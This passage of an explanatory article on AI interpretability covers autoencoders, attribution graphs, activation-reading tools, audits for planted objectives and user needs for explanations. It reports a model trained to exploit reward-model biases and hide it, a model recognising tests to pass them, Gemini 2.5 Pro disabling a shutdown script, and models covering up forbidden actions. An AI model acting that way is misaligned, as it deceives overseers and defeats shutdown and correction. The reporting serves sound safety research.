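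The two-neuron network shows why the second term is necessary. Its three directions sum to zero, so the activations (1, 0) equal "new policy" at strength 1, but also "new policy" at 1.5 plus the other two at 0.5 each. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is the correct description.

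The same penalty can favour a wrong description. The letter about water damage under a new policy needs two features at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. If the autoencoder has a spare unit, it can learn a fourth feature that points halfway between the two and describe the letter with a penalty of only λ. The engineer would then find a feature for "new policy with water damage", although the network stores the two separately. The penalty also distorts the strengths. With λ = 0.2, the loss for (1, 0) is lowest at a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error.

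The features come without names, so researchers collect the passages in which a feature is most active, look for what those passages have in common and write a label, or have a language model do so.

### From features to a graph

An autoencoder can show that the "new policy" feature is active at layer 30, but not which earlier features activated it or how it affects later computation. Attribution graphs, the maps that showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, show these connections.

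Ameisen and colleagues build one by first training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a language model has an attention step and a network of neurons that processes each token separately. The transcoder learns to predict the output of these networks using features that are mostly inactive. Its loss again combines a reconstruction error with a penalty on active features. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

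Researchers then replace the neurons with the transcoder, which gives a replacement model built from parts they can label. This model is only a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement produced the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. For a single prompt, researchers can make the outputs match exactly by copying the original's attention patterns and adding "error nodes" that correct the transcoder's errors. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that both models reach the output in the same way.

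The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the value

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*ₛ is the activity of the source and *w* is the strength of the connection between them. A source with an activity of 2.0 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the target. If we add up all the edges that lead into a feature, we get its total input, so within the replacement model nothing about the feature's activity is left unexplained, apart from whatever comes in through the error nodes.

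About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program therefore removes nodes and edges that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

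Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one test, the model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and it correctly wrote "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mostly affected where the model's attention went, which their method leaves out.

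### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The two paths meet in features that promote the word "Austin". The model therefore seems to take two steps, although the researchers also found signs of a shortcut alongside them.

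Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers had to test the graph against the original. They changed the activity of a group of features while the original model was running and observed what happened. To suppress a group, they set its activity to a negative multiple of the normal value.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
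| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's continuation is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

To replace Texas with California, the researchers first found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then returned to the original prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model named the capital of California, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

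### Why an intervention is better evidence than a label

A label is someone's summary of the passages in which a feature was active, and the same passages often fit several labels. A feature that is active on "Dallas", "Houston" and "San Antonio" could stand for Texas, large Texan cities or the American South. Even a perfect label only describes when the feature is active, not whether it affected the output. The Texas features might have become active only because Dallas and Texas occur together in so much text, while the model produced "Austin" from a memorised sentence.

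If that were so, replacing Texas with California would not have changed the answer. Instead, the answer changed to Sacramento, the one city that the two-step account predicts. Damaging a model at random can easily spoil its answer but would hardly ever change it to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also settled their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

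Interventions have their own weaknesses. The researchers' procedure holds some features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so part of the agreement with the graph is automatic. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. A strong intervention may also push the activations into a state that no real text would produce. When the researchers injected features for places other than American states, they sometimes had to inject them more strongly, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. The swap to California shows that the Texas step can decide the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes without intervention.

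### Putting activations into words

A graph takes an expert hours to read. In 2026 Anthropic published two techniques that turn activations directly into words. The company says it increasingly applies its methods to real models instead of only mapping mechanisms.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented the more elaborate one in May. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activations. If *V*(*h*) is the text and *R* is the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

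‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a passage of text instead of a list of feature strengths. The researchers score the reconstruction by the fraction of error it removes compared with always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Their finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

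This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. So before the main training, the researchers trained both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They showed it a piece of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text ends. This made the verbaliser's output readable, but the verbaliser began by imitating one model's guesses about what goes on in another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

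### Checking the words

The two copies might develop a private code, with the text carrying information in its choice of words rather than its meaning. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the researchers found little evidence of a code.

They also edited explanations to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though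 some of the lines were odd.

The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not supply the answer, so the explanation seems to have captured something the answer depended on. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result through the public version of the service.

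Explanations can still be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's explanation included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a plausible source. Such false claims were common, and they did not become rarer during training even as the reconstructions improved. This is probably because the reconstructor can still produce nearly the right activations from an explanation that names the right dynasty but the wrong book. Deleting a single true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

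They therefore look for broad themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which proved more reliable than isolated details. But they could establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning have no comparable check. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might infer a likely thought from the topic. Given activations that represent only "insurance claim, recent policy", it could write that the model suspects fraud, because suspicion usually comes next in such stories. The engineer would then have a fluent but invented explanation of the flag.

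Combining methods helps because one can check what another suggests. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked it to work out a sum with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had already calculated 491 before it used the tool, and they referred to deception at the token where it gave the answer. An attribution graph confirmed the early calculation but not the deception. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which came from the question, outweighed one for "ends in 92", which came from the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

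### The Jacobian lens

The other technique, which *Verbalizable Representations* introduced in July, produces a ranked list of words instead of paragraphs. It is based on which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later in the text, if the activations at some layer changed slightly.

A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities, with an entry for the effect of each number at one layer on each number at another. The researchers calculate it for layer ℓ and average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

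*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *t* is the token whose activations change, and *t*′ is that token or any later one. Suppose a slight change in some direction raises the final layer's score for "spider" by 0.4 in one text and 0.6 in another, and lowers it by 0.1 in a third. The average is 0.3, so across texts the direction tends to make the model write "spider". To read new activations, the lens multiplies them by *J*(ℓ) and applies the model's usual last step, which turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

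When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the expected new answer ranked first after the swap in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

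The direction for "spider" might contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the unspoken animal or country typically took effect at layers about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer. If both kinds of swap had worked through the answer, they should have taken effect at the same layers.

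They also compared the lens with ordinary probes. For 90 prompts, they built a probe for the unspoken step by averaging the activations over texts that implied it and subtracting the average over other texts. They then split each probe into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when they prevented the swap from affecting the lens part. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little effect on the answer.

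The lens can follow several steps of a calculation in a row. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Someone reading only the model's output would see only 49.

### How a lens reading can mislead

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. It shows "prompt injection", an attack hidden in a text, as two words that the reader has to put together. The list also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Handler", "claimant" and "suspicious" might all be on the list for the flooded kitchen, but the engineer couldn't tell from it who suspects whom. At some layers, especially in the first third of the model, the words make no sense.

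A sensible list can also be misleading. In the experiment with the Spanish passages, "Spanish" was on the lens's list even during tasks that did not depend on it. The lens can also miss information that the model seems to use. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right places, but the lens showed a character count only when the researchers asked for it. Routine computations can evidently bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it too, and they do not claim that watching the lens is enough to detect one.

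Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a refinement of the lens in October. Some positions in the sample texts give very noisy sensitivities, which spoil the average. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows intermediate steps more reliably. They present this as an early result, and the lens is still restricted to a list of words.

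### Finding a planted objective

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. To create a realistic search with a known answer, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as favoring answers that don't advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model did whatever it had learned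 that reward models score highly, even when this was bad for the user.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

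Access to the training data may have mattered more than the ability to read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later work with automated auditors in which a sparse autoencoder helped if its training texts included the invented documents and failed if they didn't. The autoencoder may mainly have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. In practice, an auditor may not have the relevant data, or the problem may not come from any particular document.

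Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the audit with natural language autoencoders trained only on general text. The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded if it discovered that the strange habits came from knowledge of reward models' errors. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent when it had other interpretability tools but no autoencoder. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found explanations from the autoencoder that described this as a known bias of reward models.

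This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent and each had a 12 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success 72 per cent of the time. But an auditor who doesn't already know the answer would have ten conflicting reports and no certain way to pick the right one.

The result also depended on choices an auditor might get wrong. Explanations of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while explanations from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. The natural language autoencoder helped the auditor find the motive that connected those habits, but did not help it find significantly more of them. When the auditor could search the early training documents, it found the fictional study so quickly that the explanations were of no further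 use.

All methods that read activations require a copy of the model or the developer's cooperation. An outside auditor who can only send letters to the insurer's model and record its scores is in the same position as the team that failed.

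## Why are large models hard to understand from the inside?

The insurer's engineer can read every weight and record every activation, so she has all the data about what the model computes. It is hard to turn this data into an account that a person can check. Google DeepMind and Anthropic did much to develop methods for this, but by the end of 2026 neither was mainly aiming for a complete account of a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by researchers from companies and universities, concluded that the field must solve many problems before it can deliver most of its practical benefits.

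### The unexplained remainder

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of those prompts were short, so the share may well be lower for the long documents and conversations that people give to chatbots. The graphs are hard to interpret partly because they contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model misses and which nobody can label.

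In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used another method to measure how much an autoencoder fails to capture. They trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations at one layer. With this substitution, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The reconstruction therefore lacked information that GPT-4 needs to predict text as well as it normally does.

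### Several explanations can fit one network

Even a method that left no part of a model unexplained might not give a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation.

Suppose a model flags a claim if either the policy is new or the claim is large, but not both. It could check whether at least one condition is true and then exclude cases where both are. Or it could look separately for a new policy with a small claim and for an old policy with a large one. Both procedures flag the same claims, so no number of flags can show which one the model uses.

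Researchers often start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its components do. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits in the same network reproduced the behaviour, and that several interpretations fitted a single circuit. They also tried the reverse, starting with a candidate algorithm and using interventions to look for activations that carry it out. Several algorithms passed these tests, and a single algorithm could match different sets of activations.

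Nobody can check every candidate in a large model, so it is unclear how bad the problem is there. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the features of the same model got different results, but it gives no figures.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the engineer wants the model to stop penalising new customers, any account that correctly predicts the effect of her repair will do, and Méloux and colleagues accept that this standard may be good enough. The insurer is in a weaker position if it assures a regulator that the model ignores surnames, because accounts with and without surnames may both fit the model's behaviour.

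### Readable features in an untrained model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models that had never been trained, so their weights were still random numbers. The autoencoders still found features that looked meaningful. An automated program that writes labels for features and scores them gave similar scores to random and trained models across a range of model sizes.

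A model with random weights scrambles its input without erasing it, so a letter that contains the word "flood" produces different activations from one that contains "theft". An autoencoder can find the direction for "flood", and the label will be correct. But the label describes only the letter's contents, because the model has done nothing with the word worth explaining.

A readable label with a good score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. Researchers can control for this by running the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, much as drug trials include a placebo. The result weakens the evidence less for experiments that change a model's behaviour. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California inside a model, it answered "Sacramento", which a random model could not have done because it contains no information about capitals.

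The labels researchers give to a model's features can also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature labelled "God", which might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to God.

### When a simple probe does better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary probe, which can use every activation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this was largely false. The team got similarly poor results when it tried to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model, so it cut back this research.

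In hindsight the result is not very surprising, since a classifier given only the features cannot use what the autoencoder left out. The team had spent months improving scores on the standard measure, which is how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations with a given number of features, but could not tell what a better score was good for. Although perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, nobody could say how much error was acceptable.

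Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders powerful tools for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. Anthropic has also kept working on them, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included a new variant by Der, Kamath and Thompson. The DeepMind result is a good reason to prefer a probe for a known problem, such as recognising letters about new policies, but a much weaker reason to prefer one for finding out what else might be wrong.

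### Labels, hours and new versions

At one minute each, labelling the 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write most of the labels, but those labels still have to be checked.

Checking a random sample of 400 labels is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about five percentage points, but it doesn't show which of the other labels are wrong. If 10 per cent are wrong and the errors are independent, an explanation that relies on 12 labelled features has only a 28 per cent chance of having every label right. The engineer has to check those 12 labels by hand, then check more when the next letter activates different features.

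Researchers may not have time to explain a model before a newer one replaces it. Lindsey and colleagues published their study in March 2025, five months after the model they studied was released. By December 2026, Anthropic's researchers were writing about Claude Mythos 5.2. A new model has new weights, so it needs a new transcoder, new labels and new graphs. General findings may carry over, such as that a model can work on two paths in parallel, but an insurer needs to know about the version it is using.

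### Why one known mechanism doesn't rule out another

Suppose the engineer overcomes these difficulties and finds a path from the policy's start date to the score for "yes". She suppresses it and the score falls. She has shown that the path exists and matters for this letter, but she hasn't ruled out a second path from the customer's surname to the same score.

One good example can show that a mechanism exists, but showing that it is absent requires searching everywhere it could be. An attribution graph is a poor tool for that search because it includes only features that are active on one prompt. If a mechanism that uses surnames is active on one letter in 10,000, a test of 1,000 letters has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A model might also behave badly only in circumstances that the testers never created.

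What each method leaves unexplained matters most when the engineer wants to rule out an influence. An error node that accounts for 5 per cent of a score matters little if she is looking for the main cause of the output, but it could contain the entire effect of surnames.

### Two laboratories change their aims

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, researchers first choose a real problem in AI safety, then find a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the problem. They try the simplest methods on it before any elaborate ones.

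Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic, which ran its usual tests for misbehaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers made the test detect misbehaviour again without knowing how most of the model worked. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction.

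DeepMind's researchers investigated another case without looking inside the model. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that the conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. The researchers rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time.

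Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into components. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

His reasons have more to do with urgency than with failure. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people catch less by reading their text. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they cannot wait for a complete account of how the model works.

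Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that researchers will pursue higher task scores instead of understanding. Methods that use a model's internals require more resources than prompting, but under this approach they have to match or beat prompting on the same task. Researchers would then keep the methods that raise the score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. For example, natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose, help an auditor find a planted objective, but nobody can trace a sentence in the description to a particular part of the activations.

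Nanda and colleagues accept some of this. They warn that a lie detector could do very well on a proxy task by catching only explicit admissions, yet miss strategic deception. They also grant that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and say that their team disagrees about how much of it to do. They reply that a proxy task can test understanding, for instance when researchers have to predict what a model will do in a new situation.

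That seems right for faults someone has already thought of. The insurer could set one proxy task for surnames and another for spelling, and would be foolish to wait for a complete theory. But the approach offers the least reassurance about faults nobody has turned into a task, and the ambitious programme was supposed to catch those.

### The case that neurons are already readable

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped start the field at OpenAI and spread the view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks he and others misread the evidence.

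Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata re-examined the images and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is better evidence than a label that only fits the original pictures, because "V shape" also explains why the neuron does not respond to some similar images.

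Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to more things related to its first meaning as training continues. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr", and the Bengali led him to "pr" as well. According to the theory of superposition, the features that share a neuron are unrelated. Cammarata argues that the network treats them as similar and that people have failed to see the similarity.

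He also has figures for language models:

| Model | Share of neurons or poles | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 tools | 1.7% of neurons | Interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% of 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Roughly 90% of neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 7% of neuron poles | Two related jobs |
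| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 2–4% of neuron poles | Not yet understood |

A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, so a pole is apparently one side of a neuron. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi quotes Cammarata as finding similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

If this holds up, it weakens several of the obstacles. Engineers could study the model's own neurons instead of using an autoencoder, which leaves things out. Cammarata also expects the work to get easier over time, as in a crossword, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of its neighbours. He suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than looking for "deception" among neurons that nobody understands. His boldest claim, which he calls highly speculative, is that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

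### How strong is the evidence?

Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B as preliminary. The technical companion paper was not yet out when he published the essay, so outside researchers had not reviewed the methods. Commercial interests are also involved. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history.

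The standard for "one main meaning" is a bigger weakness of the GPT-2 XL result than chance, since the margin of error for a random sample of 500 neurons is only about four percentage points. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that the essay defines the term too loosely and that several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. Zvi also warns against comparing 1.7 per cent with 90 per cent, because the two figures do not measure the same thing.

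One of Cammarata's own labels illustrates the concern. It describes a neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. The neuron may track this, but an imaginative reader or an AI tool can find a theme in almost any set of passages. A fair test would fix the label first, then use it to predict the neuron's activity on new passages, including some that nearly fit the label. A random network would also be a useful control.

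Even a strict audit might not rule out superposition. In the two-neuron network that stored three features of a claim, the first neuron is positive only for new policies and negative for both water damage and missing receipts. The second is positive only for water damage and negative only for missing receipts. Three of the four poles correspond to a single feature, so an audit by poles would rate this network 75 per cent clean, although it was built to demonstrate superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also argues that neurons can have several meanings without superposition.

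Earlier experiments also suggest a mixed picture. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network that contains the cat and car neuron. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that single neurons had not shown and that filled gaps in the known set. If neurons were the complete list of building blocks, that set should have had no gaps. However, autoencoders can produce features that aren't in the network, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

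### Readable neurons and dangerous plans

Nanda also objects that a neuron's role can depend on which other neurons are active with it, which would be a problem even if every label were right. In his deliberately silly example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The number of possible combinations supports his objection. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the kind Cammarata studies, which can form more than a trillion pairs, and a real computation involves far more than two neurons. The unexplained 2 to 4 per cent of poles would also amount to roughly 65,000 to 131,000.

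Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. This is compatible with Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent, because Cammarata counts neurons whose main job someone can name, while Hilton seems to mean understanding how the parts produce behaviour.

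Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, but in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than many other things scientists study, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Zvi considers the essay good work that enthusiasts oversold, which seems a fair reading for now. Cammarata has given good reasons to look again at neurons that researchers dismissed as muddled, but he hasn't shown that reading them one at a time will reveal what a model will do.

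### Training a model to be readable

Developers could also avoid some of this difficulty by training models differently. In June 2022, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online research series, that changing the simple function inside each neuron increased the share of neurons that appeared to match human concepts.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so an engineer has fewer paths to follow. The researchers chose simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the model that the task did not need.

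In one task, the model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention step then copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the text, and the model writes the matching mark. A person can follow the whole process and test each step by removing it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

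Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model, in which most weights are zero, needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a fixed size, forcing more weights to zero makes a model easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights.

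If a sparse model could read claim letters, the insurer might still find it worth having. If an ordinary model costs a tenth of a penny per letter, the sparse one would cost between 10 pence and £1, which is little compared with the cost of delaying an honest claim for a flooded kitchen. A company that answers billions of chatbot messages would find the same increase much harder to accept. Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results in which they link a sparse model to an ordinary one and use the sparse model to help explain the ordinary one, so a company could keep its existing model.

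## What explanations do users and the law demand?

The claimant with the flooded kitchen wants her money, so she needs to know which statement in her letter to correct or support with a document, not what any neuron in the insurer's model does. Other people have to make different decisions about the same model, and European law gives some of them a right to information.

### Who needs to know what

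In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) start from the decisions people have to make. They use "transparency" more broadly than openness, to mean anything that gives people an appropriate understanding of a system. They argue that it should be judged by whether it helps people reach their goals. Someone who asks a chatbot for a comic poem may need very little transparency. Liao and Vaughan also distinguish functional understanding, knowing what a system can do and where it fails, from mechanistic understanding, knowing how it works.

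Developers have the most use for the mechanism, because they have to find and repair faults. But a technique that reveals something about the mechanism may not help them. Liao and Vaughan describe their own experiment with two common interpretability techniques meant to help data scientists find problems in datasets and models. They found evidence that the techniques hindered the data scientists by making them overconfident.

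Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Practice*, stress that explanations for doctors must be medically relevant and fit the way doctors work. Suppose a model reads a patient's hospital notes and suggests a blood clot in the lung. The doctor deciding about that patient could use the sentence about a recent long flight that prompted the suggestion, along with the model's error rate for similar patients. A list of active features at layer 30 would only slow her down.

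A person refused a service may want to correct a wrong fact, change her circumstances or contest the decision. A list of the data used is enough to correct a fact, but to know which circumstances to change, she has to know what would have led to a different outcome. To contest the decision, she also needs someone with the power to reverse it. Liao and Vaughan warn that information people cannot act on frustrates them and can give them a false sense of control.

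An auditor often learns more from many outputs than from an explanation of one. Suppose the insurer's model wrongly flags 20 of 400 honest letters from native speakers and 36 of 400 from other customers. If the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in a hundred. The auditor therefore has good reason to suspect unequal treatment, even without explaining any individual flag.

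| Who | Decision | What they need to know | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to repair and whether to release | Which inputs cause errors, and why | Errors she can reproduce, and a repair that removes them |
| Clinician | Whether to act on a suggestion for one patient | What in the notes prompted it, and how reliable it is for such patients | The relevant passages and tests on similar patients |
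| Person refused a service | Whether to correct, accept or contest the refusal | Which facts counted, and what would have changed the result | A tested statement of what would have changed it, and a route of appeal |
| Auditor | Whether a claim about the system is true | How the version in use behaves across groups and conditions | Her own tests, or complete records that she can sample |
| Regulator | Whether to permit, restrict or fine | Who is responsible, what the system is for and what testing found | Documents tied to a particular version, and the power to check them |

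Nobody in the insurer's case has all of this information. Liao and Vaughan distinguish between the original model, its adapted version and the application built around it. The model's developer knows about the training data but not the insurer's threshold of 0.6, while the insurer may know almost nothing about the training data.

Even people with the right information may not know how to present it. In earlier research by Liao, Vaughan and collaborators, practitioners documenting a dataset were unsure how much detail to include and who would read it. Designers and analysts without technical training can find standard documentation too technical and long.

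### A refusal over €10 a month

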